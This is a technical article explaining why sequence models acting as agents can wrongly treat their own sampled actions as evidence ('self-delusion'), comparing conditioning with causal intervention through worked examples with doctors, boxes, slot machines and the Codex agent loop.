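# Conditioning Assumptions When Pretrained Sequence Models Act as Agents

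## From predicting a record to acting in it

A sequence model gives the probability of the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In large language models, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers first train the models on text that people wrote. Developers now also run these models as agents that search the web, edit code or carry out experiments, choosing each step based on the last result. Such an agent generates part of the sequence it predicts. Its own steps become input in the same form as the human steps in its training text, so it can draw inferences from them that would be sound only if someone else had taken those steps. In particular, it can treat its own action as evidence about the world, an error that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls self-delusion.

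### Predicting a record that others write

The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A model that learns these next-item probabilities has therefore learned the distribution over whole sequences. Training usually penalises the model by log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the item that came next. Measured in bits, the loss is one for an item given a probability of one half and three for an item given one in eight.

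The best way to keep this penalty low is conditioning, which means using Bayes' rule to update beliefs as one would after learning that an event happened. Every earlier item can be informative, because something outside the text often shaped all of it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene in a bar. A predictor that reads only the last few words misses the setting and may continue an order for drinks with a three-course menu. The paper therefore gives each document a latent context that shifts the odds of every word in it. When the sequence is a log of decisions, whoever made them is called the expert, and a hidden context is a fact about the task or the expert that shaped the actions but is missing from the record.

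Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how closely trained networks follow the Bayesian ideal. One of their sources is a coin that comes up one with probability 0.2 or 0.8, with both coins equally likely. Each sequence uses a newly drawn coin, and the network's input doesn't identify it. Before any toss, the right forecast for a one is 0.5. If the first toss is a one, the probability of having the coin that favours ones becomes 0.8 by Bayes' rule, and the forecast rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The Bayesian predictor based on the family of coins and their prior odds is the unique minimiser of the training loss, and a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) came very close to it. Over 256 predictions, the loss of a network trained on just these two coins was 2.293 bits lower than that of a network trained on coins of every bias.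 The difference between the two ideal predictors was 2.290 bits.

A network that learns to predict in this way also learns the assumptions built into its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of inference from a prompt, which is efficient on familiar kinds of task but inherits the assumptions of the pretraining mixture. Feder and Urbanke trained a network on sequences in which each token labels a pair of symbols that evolve independently of each other, then tested it on sequences with the labels shuffled. Nothing in the training prior fits a shuffled source, so longer sequences cannot correct the forecast. In one setting, the theoretical lasting excess loss was 2.237 bits per token, and the network's excess loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309.

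Those networks only read tosses. Suppose the coin network writes a toss itself. It samples a one, which has probability 0.5, and appends it, and its next forecast is again 0.68. A second self-written one raises the forecast to 0.76. This is the correct way to generate a plausible sequence, because the generated sequences have the same statistics as the training data. But the raised forecasts are wrong for a real coin lying on a table, because nobody has tossed that coin and the chance of a one is still 0.5.

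### One turn of an agent loop

An agent's history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and its policy is the rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) shows how a single sequence model can cover both the agent and its environment. If one writes the interaction as a string of tokens (task, observation, action, observation, action), next-token prediction serves as a policy where an action comes next and as a forecast of the environment where an observation comes next.

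Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a current example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the items in its history one by one. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a list of items and sends it to the model, which samples a continuation. If the continuation requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the list, and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

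| Item in the history | Who produced it | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool list, permissions | Developers and harness | What the model may do, and with which tools |
| Surroundings | Harness | Working directory and type of shell |
| Request | User | Add a diagram to the README |
| Reasoning | Model | A short plan |
| Tool call | Model | A shell command that prints the README |
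| Tool output | Environment | The text of the file |
| Closing message | Model | A report that the diagram is in place |
| Reply | User | A complaint that the bike shed is missing |

Each new query's list begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the model's earlier plans and commands remain in its input alongside the user's words and the file's contents. Tags record who produced each item, but what the model should infer from its own items depends on how it was trained to use the tags. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and when the list grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. In an early version, the replacement was a summary written by the model, so later queries contained the model's own prose in place of text from the user and the environment.

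In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) reduce the loop to two alternating draws. The model draws an action a(t) from its policy given the history h(t−1), and the environment then draws a result x(t) given that history and action. Appending both to h(t−1) gives the new history h(t). The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so during the task the agent can learn only from the history.

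An action influences the model's later beliefs in two ways. First, it determines what result comes back, such as which page the model reads after a search query or what the next test shows after a code edit. Learning from these results is uncontroversial. Second, the action itself becomes part of the history. It is unclear, and disputed, what the model should conclude from the action's presence alone.

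Coding agents are no longer pure predictors of human text, because developers follow pretraining with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, some of it on the model's own attempts. Training on histories that the model itself produced is called on-policy, as opposed to off-policy training on histories that others produced. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) still describes today's agents as text predictors that engineers have retrofitted for control. It argues that on-policy fine-tuning reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, mostly for the engineering reason that permissions, retry rules and the format of memory remain outside the model. How much of the purely inferential problem remains after such training is a separate question that experiments would have to answer.

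### Two assumptions that the loop borrows

When a pretrained model's next-item predictions serve as its policy, the loop takes over two assumptions that were true of the training record.

The first assumption is that the past actions in the history came from the same kind of author as the actions in training. When a programmer writes a call to a function named parse_v2, the call is good evidence that parse_v2 exists, because programmers usually check before they call a function. A model that has learned to predict code should use that evidence. If the model guessed the name itself, the call is no evidence that the function exists, but a predictor that conditions in the ordinary way will still treat it as if a programmer had written it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a factual question. A model that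 does not know who wrote a research paper picks the name Maxwell at random, then reads the name back at the next step and becomes more confident in it. In the coding case, running the program produces an error, which may soon correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that how the model treats its own actions matters little when observations reveal a lot about the hidden context.

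The second assumption concerns future actions. When a model predicts how an action will turn out, it also predicts what the writer will do next, and it bases that prediction on the people who wrote its training data. Suppose that a thorough rewrite of a program works only if the next ten edits are all competent, and that most people who start such a rewrite fail. Starting one is then evidence of a bad outcome. A model that chooses actions by the outcomes they predict will avoid the rewrite, even if it would have made all ten edits correctly. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and they expect it to make agents too cautious about plans that need several good actions in a row.

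Both problems differ from the one that specialists in imitation learning usually worry about. In that older problem, which Zhu describes, a policy learns from histories that demonstrators produced but acts on histories that its own actions produce. A small mistake leads it into situations that the training data hardly covered, where it makes larger ones. Better prediction and wider data reduce that problem, but the borrowed assumptions do harm even when prediction is perfect. Ortega and colleagues state that when there are hidden variables, the bias persists no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has. Douglas and colleagues likewise rule out a bigger model with more of the same data as a cure. In the coin network, for example, the forecast of 0.68 is already the best possible one about a toss the network has read, so further training on recorded tosses would not change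 it.

### Seeing an action and setting one

A hypothetical example of a doctor's prescriptions shows the distinction that the rest depends on. Suppose half the patients with some illness have a severe form and half have a mild one. The doctor examines each patient and usually prescribes a strong drug only for severe cases. The record lists prescriptions and recoveries but not diagnoses.

| | Severe | Mild |
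|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 50% | 50% |
| Share to whom the doctor gives the drug | 90% | 10% |
| Recovery with the drug | 50% | 90% |
| Recovery without the drug | 30% | 80% |

A reader who sees in the record that a patient got the drug should raise the probability of severe illness from 50% to 90%. The patient's probability of recovery is then 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%. For a patient who did not get the drug, it is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 80% = 75%. These conditional probabilities, P(recovery | drug) and P(recovery | no drug), are the correct predictions for this doctor's patients.

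If a lottery decides who gets the drug, a prescription carries no information about the diagnosis, so the probability of severe illness stays at 50%. Recovery with the drug is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, and without it 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. An intervention sets an action from outside in this way, so that the action carries no information about its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(a), so the two new figures are P(recovery | do(drug)) and P(recovery | do(no drug)). The drug helps both groups of patients, even though patients who got it did worse in the doctor's record.

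In symbols, with θ for the hidden context, a for the action and o for the outcome:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

The sums run over the possible values of θ and differ only in the last factor. Conditioning weights each diagnosis by its probability after one has seen the prescription, while intervening uses its probability before. Ortega and colleagues work through the same contrast in a puzzle about two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog.

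The problem here is a confounder, a hidden common cause of an action and its outcome, which makes conditioning and intervening give different answers. It is common in medical research. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* describes confounding by indication, where the reason for prescribing a drug is itself associated with the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe late in diabetes, so heart attacks due to the disease can look like an effect of the treatment. Randomised trials address this problem for the same reason that the lottery does. According to the European consensus in *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, only randomisation with concealed allocation balances the groups on unknown confounders as well as known ones.

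If a sequence model trained on the doctor's record takes the doctor's place without access to the diagnosis, it prescribes the drug half the time, as the doctor did. Its sampling step is in effect the lottery, so only half of the patients who get the drug are severely ill. But if the model conditions on the prescription it has just written, it proceeds as if the patient were severely ill with probability 90%. If the doctor sent all severe cases and no others to hospital, the model will send 90% of the patients who get the drug there. A model that chose treatments by the recovery rates it predicts would do harm in another way. It would compare 54% with the drug to 75% without it, withhold the drug from everybody, and get a recovery rate of 55% when 70% was achievable.

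The gap closes if the record includes the diagnosis. Among severe cases, recovery with the drug is 50% whether a doctor or a lottery assigned it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) states that, in general, conditional and interventional probabilities coincide when the agent conditions on its action and the full state, and no unobserved factor affects both the action and the outcome. Without the diagnosis, the record alone does not determine which figures to use. If the doctor had prescribed by coin toss and the drug really did lower recovery from 75% to 54%, the recovery rates with and without the drug would match those in the record. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the actions were chosen.

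### Four views of the problem

Researchers hold four competing views on what an agent should do about this. Ortega and colleagues hold that a model's own actions are interventions, so it should learn from their results but never from the fact that it took them. Others rely on the condition Madapathi states and hold that ordinary conditioning is safe once the record contains everything that shaped the expert's actions. Douglas and colleagues would retrain the model on its own actions until the author it has learned to predict is itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, hold that an agent should predict its own actions along with everything else and may rightly treat them as evidence, for instance about what a copy of itself will do.

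## The view that a model's own actions are not evidence

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed this view at the University of Cambridge, more than a decade before developers ran language models in agent loops. They were studying adaptive control, in which a designer must build an agent for an environment that is not fully known. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), they assume that the designer can list the possible environments and has a good expert for each one. The designer must then combine the experts into a single agent that soon acts like the expert for the actual environment.

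### The Bayesian control rule

An obvious way to combine the experts is to treat the whole stream of actions and observations as data. The agent gives each expert a weight, draws each action from the weighted mixture, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule on the whole history. This mixture is the best predictor on average for someone who only watches the stream. Its flaw for an agent is that when the agent happens to draw an action that one expert favours, that expert gains weight before the agent observes the result.

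The Bayesian control rule drops this part of the update. Write m for an expert together with the environment it suits, w(m) for its weight and h for the history. The agent draws an action a, receives an observation o, and changes the weights as follows:

P(a | h) = Σ P(a | m, h) w(m)

new w(m) ∝ P(o | m, h, a) w(m)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the agent rescales the new weights so that they sum to one. The second line uses the action only as a known fact that helps predict the observation. It leaves out P(a | m, h), the probability that expert m would have chosen the action.

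Ortega and Braun prove that only this rule minimises the expected deviation from the right expert, provided that past actions count as interventions. The proof assumes that they do, so the case for the view depends on the arguments for that assumption.

Their main argument is a thought experiment about a statistician. She fits a model with unknown parameters θ to a data point x1, then uses the model to simulate a second point, x2. She would never add x2 to her data, because it reflects only what she already believed. Now suppose that the source waits for x2 before it produces a third point, x3, which depends on x2. She can learn from x3, and to do so she must take into account what x2 was. But the correct posterior still omits the probability of x2 under each hypothesis:

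P(θ | x1, do(x2), x3) ∝ P(θ) P(x1 | θ) P(x3 | θ, x1, x2)

This is because she produced x2 from x1 and a random number. Once she has taken account of x1, she can learn nothing more about θ from x2, so counting it as data would be a mistake. An agent that samples its actions from its own predictions is in the same position at every step. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) argue that an agent can learn from an observation because the observation can surprise it, but cannot learn from an action it chose itself, because that action cannot surprise it.

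The 2008 paper also makes a stronger claim, that inference on one's own actions is "logically inconsistent and leads to paradoxes". Ortega and Braun support this by citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a smaller, visible sum. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the box only if it foresaw that the player would take the box alone. A player who treats the choice as evidence takes only the box, even though its contents are already fixed and taking both would add the visible sum.

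The citation gives the claim limited support. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would be evidence of, recommends taking only the closed box, and one can reject that advice without finding a contradiction in it. The statistician's case is more secure because her draw has no link to θ beyond the data she has already used, whereas the predictor's forecast supplies such a link in Newcomb's problem.

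Most work on control and reinforcement learning does not face this difficulty. As Ortega and colleagues explain, practitioners leave the agent out of the probability model and use an action only to select which distribution of outcomes applies, so they reach the interventional answer without any special step. The difficulty arises when one model assigns probabilities to both actions and observations, as a sequence model does.

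### A prize and a frog

Ortega and colleagues, by then at DeepMind, applied the argument to learned sequence models using a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The record lists which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not the arrangement. In the record, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

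A model that only reads the record predicts it well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once it reads that the expert opened box 1, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and predicts a prize with probability 1.

Now suppose that the model makes the choice without knowing the arrangement. It samples a box from its forecast, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If it conditions on that choice, it applies Bayes' rule with the expert's habits:

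P(prize in box 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

The model then predicts a prize with probability 1. If the coin had chosen box 2, it would have predicted a prize there with the same probability.

The calculation goes wrong at the figures 1 and 0, which are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 under each arrangement. The model chose without knowing the arrangement, so its own probability of opening box 1 was the same under both. Call it q:

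P(prize in box 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × q) / (1/2 × q + 1/2 × q) = 1/2

The q cancels out whatever its value, and the forecast probability of a prize becomes 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, which is correct. Ortega and colleagues compare this correction to a mechanism in which the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command, so that the body's own movements are not mistaken for outside events. Researchers have proposed that this mechanism is why people cannot tickle themselves.

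When the box is open, the model also has an observation o to learn from. With θ for the hidden arrangement, the two posteriors are:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the likelihood of the action. Both keep P(o | θ, a), which lets the agent learn from an action's effects. The table shows an example in which a model picks box 1.

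| Stage | Probability that the prize is in box 1, conditioning | The same, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After choosing box 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After finding the prize | 1 | 1 |
| After finding the frog | Undefined | 0 |

The entry is undefined because the conditioning model assigns zero probability to a frog. If the prize is in box 1, opening that box cannot reveal a frog, and if it is in box 2, the expert would not have opened box 1. Both products are therefore zero, and normalizing them with Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

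If the expert erred even one time in a hundred, the entry would be 0 in both columns. A frog in box 1 proves that the prize is in box 2, so a single look would correct the delusion. The delusion can do lasting harm only where the results of actions are less conclusive.

### Many steps and Thompson sampling

In a longer interaction, the agent leaves out the likelihood of each of its actions in turn. If the hidden context θ stays fixed, the posterior after round t follows from the one before it:

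P(θ | do(a1…at), o1…ot) ∝ P(ot | θ, a1…at, o1…ot−1) × P(θ | do(a1…at−1), o1…ot−1)

This is the Bayesian control rule again, with θ in place of m. In every round, ordinary conditioning would also multiply the right-hand side by the probability that the expert would have taken action a_t. Ortega and colleagues also treat contexts that change from round to round. This adds a factor for how the context changes, but none for the agent's actions.

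To choose its next action, the agent averages the expert's policy over the possible contexts, weighted by this posterior. That average can be hard to compute when there are many contexts. The agent can more easily draw a single θ from the posterior and act as the expert would if that θ were true, which gives each action the same probability as the weighted average does.

This procedure is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper on testing two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. Thompson suggested that if one drug currently has a 70% probability of being better, 70% of the next patients should get it. A drug that does badly at first by chance still gets further trials, and few patients receive a drug that is very probably worse. Researchers had mostly treated the method as a useful heuristic, but Ortega and Braun derive it from uncertainty about the right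 policy together with the rule that actions are interventions.

The derivation also explains how an imitator can explore when its teacher did not. An expert who knows the best action has no need to experiment, so the record may contain no deliberate exploration. An imitator that treats its actions as interventions samples different contexts while it is uncertain, so it tries different actions. It varies them less as observations reduce its uncertainty. If the imitator instead conditions on its actions, an early random choice can remove the uncertainty that would have led it to try something else.

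The rule worked well as a controller in simulations. Ortega and Braun ran it on slot machines with ten levers of unknown quality, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. In the long run it did about as well as Gittins indices, a computationally demanding method that is optimal for a standard version of the problem, though Gittins indices did much better early on. A simpler strategy, which mostly pulls the lever with the best estimated payout and sometimes a random one, ended up pulling the best lever only 60% of the time. Neither of these other methods conditions on its own actions as if an expert had chosen them, so the test doesn't measure how much harm such conditioning does.

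### A slot machine with five arms

For that comparison, Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the other four each pay out with probability 0.25. Each arm is equally likely to be the good one. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose that a model trained on this expert pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Failure has probability 0.25 if arm 3 is the best arm and 0.75 if it isn't. A model that conditions also counts the pull itself, as though the expert had chosen it:

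P(arm 3 is best | a, o) = (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 1/3

A model that intervenes uses only the failure:

P(arm 3 is best | do(a), o) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.25 / 3.25 = 1/13

The equal prior probabilities cancel in both lines. Both models began with a 0.20 probability of pulling arm 3. After the same disappointing result, the probability of pulling it again rises to about 0.27 for the conditioning model and falls to about 0.14 for the intervening model.

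The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one, so each pull multiplies by six the odds that this arm, rather than any given other arm, is best. A failure divides those odds by three. If a model conditions on its own actions, a failed pull therefore doubles the odds in favour of the arm that failed.

| Results from the same arm | Belief that it is best, conditioning | Belief that it is best, intervening |
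|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| One failure | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| Two failures | 1/2 | 1/37 |
| One success | 9/11 | 3/7 |

More experience may not correct the mistake, because a false belief leads the model to take actions that it then treats as evidence for that belief. For example, a conditioning model might assign a probability close to 1 to a bad arm being the best. In 40 typical rounds it pulls the bad arm 24 times, with 6 successes and 18 failures, and the best arm 4 times, with 3 successes and 1 failure. The results alone should divide the odds of the bad arm against the best one by 3 to the power of 14, or about 4.8 million. But the model also counts its 20 extra pulls of the bad arm as evidence, which multiplies the odds by 6 to the power of 20, so overall they rise by a factor of about 760 million.

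Ortega and colleagues show six runs of 20 rounds in which a model imitates this expert without knowing the best arm. In three runs the model conditions on its past actions in the ordinary way, and in the other three it treats them as interventions.

| Treatment of past actions | Run | Most-pulled arm | Pulls of the best arm in 20 rounds | In the last 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 1 | A bad arm, 19 pulls | 0 | 0 |
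| Conditions | 2 | The best arm | 17 | 5 |
| Conditions | 3 | A bad arm, 14 pulls | 1 | 0 |
| Interventions | 1 | The best arm | 14 | 5 |
| Interventions | 2 | The best arm | 8 | 5 |
| Interventions | 3 | The best arm | 12 | 4 |

In the second intervening run, the model found the best arm even though it did not try it until round 11. Conditioning did best of all in the run where the model happened to settle on the right arm early. There are few runs, and they fit the published rule poorly. The rule never gives an arm a probability above 0.6, so the 18 pulls in a row of the same bad arm at the end of the first conditioning run had at most about a one in ten thousand chance. The simulation may have used a more decisive policy than the one described. The calculation for the failed pull does not depend on these runs.

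*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) had already reported the same contrast in a larger simulation, with two possible worlds and an expert suited to each. In one world, the suitable expert outputs a 0 with probability 0.9 and the environment returns a 0 with probability 0.6. In the other, the same probabilities apply to 1. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the agent that conditioned on its own actions sometimes converged on the right expert and sometimes on the wrong one, while the agent that used the control rule always converged on the right one.

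An action shifts a conditioning agent's odds between the worlds by a factor of nine, while an observation shifts them by a factor of only 1.5, so it takes more than five observations in the right direction to offset one misleading action. If the observations carried no information, the agent would still become certain of one world, and it would be wrong half the time.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes similar behavior in small language-model agents that repeat a tool call right after its failure appears in their history, but a tendency to copy earlier text could also explain this.

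### A guess that reads like knowledge

When the argument is applied to text, each word counts as a possible action. In Douglas and colleagues' Maxwell example, a model treats its own guess as an author's knowledge, an error they call auto-suggestive delusion.

Suppose a model is writing about a minor bridge and assigns 50% probability each to 1931 and 1934 as the year it opened. People who write such articles usually look the date up, and suppose 95% of them give the right year. The model samples 1931. If it then treats the date as an ordinary author's statement, its probability for 1931 rises from 50% to 95%, even though the model hasn't looked anything up.

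The model then opens a web page, its only real evidence, which gives the year as 1934. The site is right four times in five, so this should lower the probability of 1931 from 50% to 20%. But the model started from 95% because it counted its own guess as evidence, so it still gives 1931 a probability of 83%.

Ortega and colleagues state the general case with four words. The user writes x1, the model writes x2, the user writes x3, and the model must predict x4. With θ for whatever the human authors knew or intended, the two possible posteriors are:

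P(θ | x1, x2, x3) ∝ P(θ) P(x1 | θ) P(x2 | θ, x1) P(x3 | θ, x1, x2)

P(θ | x1, do(x2), x3) ∝ P(θ) P(x1 | θ) P(x3 | θ, x1, x2)

The model's own word, x2, still appears in the last factor because the user's reply may depend on it, and it remains part of the context for predicting x4. In the bridge example, a model that intervened could keep its article consistent with 1931 and still be able to correct the date. It would only stop treating the date in its text as evidence that someone knew it was 1931.

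To apply this rule, the model has to know who wrote each word. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word the model wrote and the same word from another source as different symbols. A sequence of three words with two possible values each then has 64 possible histories instead of 8. They add that the mistake could spread through training data. If developers include a model's output in a later training corpus without marking its origin, training on that corpus will reinforce the model's biases.

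*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument about models that describe images. The hidden variable is the model's internal belief about which objects an image contains, which influences both the words already written and the next word. The ordinary conditional probability therefore overstates how strongly the earlier words should affect the next one, and the model may mention objects that are not there. Because this common cause lies inside the model, the paper supports the general worry about confounded text more than the specific claim about absent, knowledgeable authors.

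### Why the record is not enough

As with the doctor's record, predicting the effect of an intervention requires both probabilities and a causal model, which specifies what depends on what. Ortega and colleagues show this by changing the story of the boxes. Suppose that the expert chooses first, and a host then puts the prize in whichever box the expert has chosen. The expert still picks each box half the time and always gets the prize, so a next-token predictor would learn the same probabilities from this record as from the original. But a model that picks a box at random will now always get the prize, so the forecast of 1 that was a delusion in the original story is correct in this one.

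The 2013 paper gives an example in which the agent does not know the causal order. A device has a green light and a red light. Under one hypothesis, green comes on half the time and red then matches it with probability 3/4. Under the other, red comes on half the time and green then matches it with probability 3/4. Each combination of lights has the same probability under both hypotheses, so merely seeing both lights on leaves the probability of each hypothesis at 1/2.

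If the agent switches the green light on and then sees red come on, the situation changes. Under "green causes red", the chance of a red light was 3/4. Under "red causes green", the agent's switch had no effect on red, so the chance was still 1/2. The probability of "green causes red" becomes:

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5

An agent that treated its own switching as a natural event would keep its probability at 1/2 and ignore this information. Experiments therefore still have a large role under the view that actions are not evidence. Switching on the light provides no evidence itself, but it makes the result more informative than the same result would be in a record. The agent benefits only if its model already includes both causal hypotheses.

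A plain next-token predictor has no separate component for such hypotheses. It learns one probability for the next item given everything before it, which already includes whatever the earlier actions revealed about who took them. Madapathi reports that language-model agents mostly lack a model of what their actions would cause, and that current models do poorly on formal questions about interventions. A network could in principle learn to treat its own words differently, but training data written entirely by others contains no examples of the difference.

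For the same reason, collecting more demonstrations does not help. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recorded run, but the imitator opens box 2. The recording does not show what would have happened next. The designers could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but in that recording the prize was in box 2. Even a dataset that contains every possible sequence has this defect. Ortega and colleagues call imitation from such a record an open problem and believe it requires explicit assumptions about the hidden context. For cases where an expert can say what should follow the model's own actions, they propose a training method called counterfactual teaching.

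### What the rule costs and how far the claim extends

Ortega and Braun do not claim that their control rule is optimal. In an example from the 2008 paper, an agent can press button A or button B. One environment rewards only k consecutive presses of A, and the other rewards only k consecutive presses of B. The best plan is to press one button k times and see whether the reward comes. An agent following the control rule cannot do this. It learns nothing until it gets a reward, so it keeps choosing A or B with equal probability, and a run of k identical presses takes about 2^k attempts, or about a million for k = 20.

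An agent that conditions on its actions would do better here about half the time. It would treat its first press of A as proof that it was in the A environment, and would press A until the reward arrived. In the B environment, it would be certain of the wrong thing and could not account for the missing reward. Conditioning acts here as a crude form of commitment, and a memory of the agent's plan could provide the same benefit without the false belief. Ortega and Braun suggest a similar remedy, in which the agent follows a single expert for several steps before drawing again. They warn that this can also fail if the environment changes over time.

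Their guarantee that the agent will end up acting like the right expert is also conditional. In *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, Ortega and Braun (2010) prove it for a finite set of experts under two assumptions and say it does not hold in general. One assumption, boundedness, limits how far the evidence for or against an expert can stray from its average, which in effect lets the agent recover from early mistakes. The other, consistency, requires that if environments look the same as long as the agent follows the right expert, the experts for those environments recommend the same actions. Otherwise, the agent might never find out which expert to follow.

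Ortega and colleagues also limit their claim about sequence models in the 2021 report. They say that choosing actions by ordinary conditioning fails in general, but they make exceptions for the cases already described, in which there is no hidden context or observations reveal most of it. They expect many practical domains to be of this kind, and expect serious trouble where observations are uninformative or ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more data to resolve the uncertainty. The report contains no measurements on language models, and its opening dialogue, in which a fast-food AI keeps insisting that cheeseburgers are on the menu, is imaginary.

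## The view that a full enough record makes ordinary conditioning safe

In the box and slot machine examples, the expert knows something decisive that the record omits. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that many records reveal more. People who think these fuller records are the norm accept the mathematics of self-delusion but expect the error to be small in practice. They would rather record more of what the expert knew than change how the model treats its own actions.

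### When conditioning and intervening agree

In the doctor's example, conditioning and intervening differed only in how they weighted the possible diagnoses. If h is the history, θ the hidden context and a the action, conditioning weights each θ by P(θ | h, a), while intervening weights it by P(θ | h).

The two forecasts agree if, given the history, nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. This can happen in two ways. The expert may have chosen the action using only the history, so that P(θ | h, a) equals P(θ | h). For example, if a thermostat reacts only to the logged temperature, someone who knows that temperature learns nothing more about the weather when the heating comes on. Alternatively, θ may affect the choice but not the outcome. A programmer's preference for tabs over spaces shows in the code but doesn't affect whether it runs, so a model that treats its own tabs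 as evidence of that preference will predict the test results just as well.

When the expert chooses actions from the history alone, the model can also condition on any number of its own actions without a false update. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each θ by P(a | θ, h). This factor is the same for every θ because the expert's choice depends only on h, so it cancels.

Madapathi concludes that when the condition holds, a generic model that takes the action as one more input can learn the effects of actions from logs without any causal machinery, provided that the logs cover the relevant actions and states. If the expert never took an action, the logs contain no record of what follows it.

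Madapathi's experiments measure how much causal methods add in such a case. They use seven simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables, where an action sets a variable to some value. A random number generator chose the actions in the training logs, so no hidden factor could influence both action and outcome. A planner simulates six candidate actions and discards those it predicts will push one variable past a safety threshold. The score is 0 for a planner that knows the true system and 1 for one that assumes actions change nothing.

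On the smaller systems, a model with a separate mechanism for each variable scored 0.25. The best generic network scored 0.33, or 0.31 when the planner filled in the values that the action sets. The gap between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, but the gap was wider, 0.18 against 0.28, for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. Replacing the structured model's explicit do-operator with a component that learned the effect from data changed its score only from 0.25 to 0.26.

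These results fit the view that a model needs little special treatment of actions when the logs are clean. They don't show how often real logs are clean, because the random actions guaranteed clean logs. Madapathi also tested no language models. An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold safety improvement, a claim Madapathi has withdrawn.

### How much a hint removes

Few records will meet the condition exactly, so it matters how fast the error shrinks as a record becomes more complete. Suppose the record of the two boxes also includes a note that names one box and is right with probability r. The expert still knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. When the note names box 1, the expert therefore opens box 1 with probability r, and so does a model that samples from its forecast.

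Whichever box the model opens, ordinary conditioning still predicts a prize with probability 1, because every box that the expert opened contained the prize. The actual chance is r if the model followed the note and 1 − r if it went against it. On average, the chance of a prize is:

r × r + (1 − r) × (1 − r) = 1 − 2r(1 − r)

The average overconfidence is therefore 2r(1 − r).

| Chance that the hint is right | Forecast chance of a prize | Actual chance, on average | Average overconfidence |
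|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Using three independent notes instead of one, each right 90% of the time, reduces the average overconfidence from 0.18 to about 0.05. Nearly all of what remains comes from cases where the notes disagree. A long prompt or a detailed camera image can contain the equivalent of many notes, so there is good reason to expect small errors in many applications.

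Some errors are much larger than the average, though. With a hint that is right 99% of the time, half of the overconfidence comes from the 1% of cases where the model happens to pick the other box. In those cases, it predicts the prize with certainty when the chance is 1%.

Errors can also build up over repeated actions. Suppose a note names the best arm of the five-armed slot machine and is right 90% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other arms. The odds for the named arm over any other given arm are then 36 to 1. The model still copies an expert who often strays from the best arm, so its first pull goes to an arm other than the named one 45% of the time. If the model conditions on its pulls, each one multiplies the pulled arm's odds against any other arm by six. Four pulls of a bad arm typically give one success and three failures. Together, the pulls and their results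 raise that arm's odds against the named arm by a factor of 144, which more than cancels the note.

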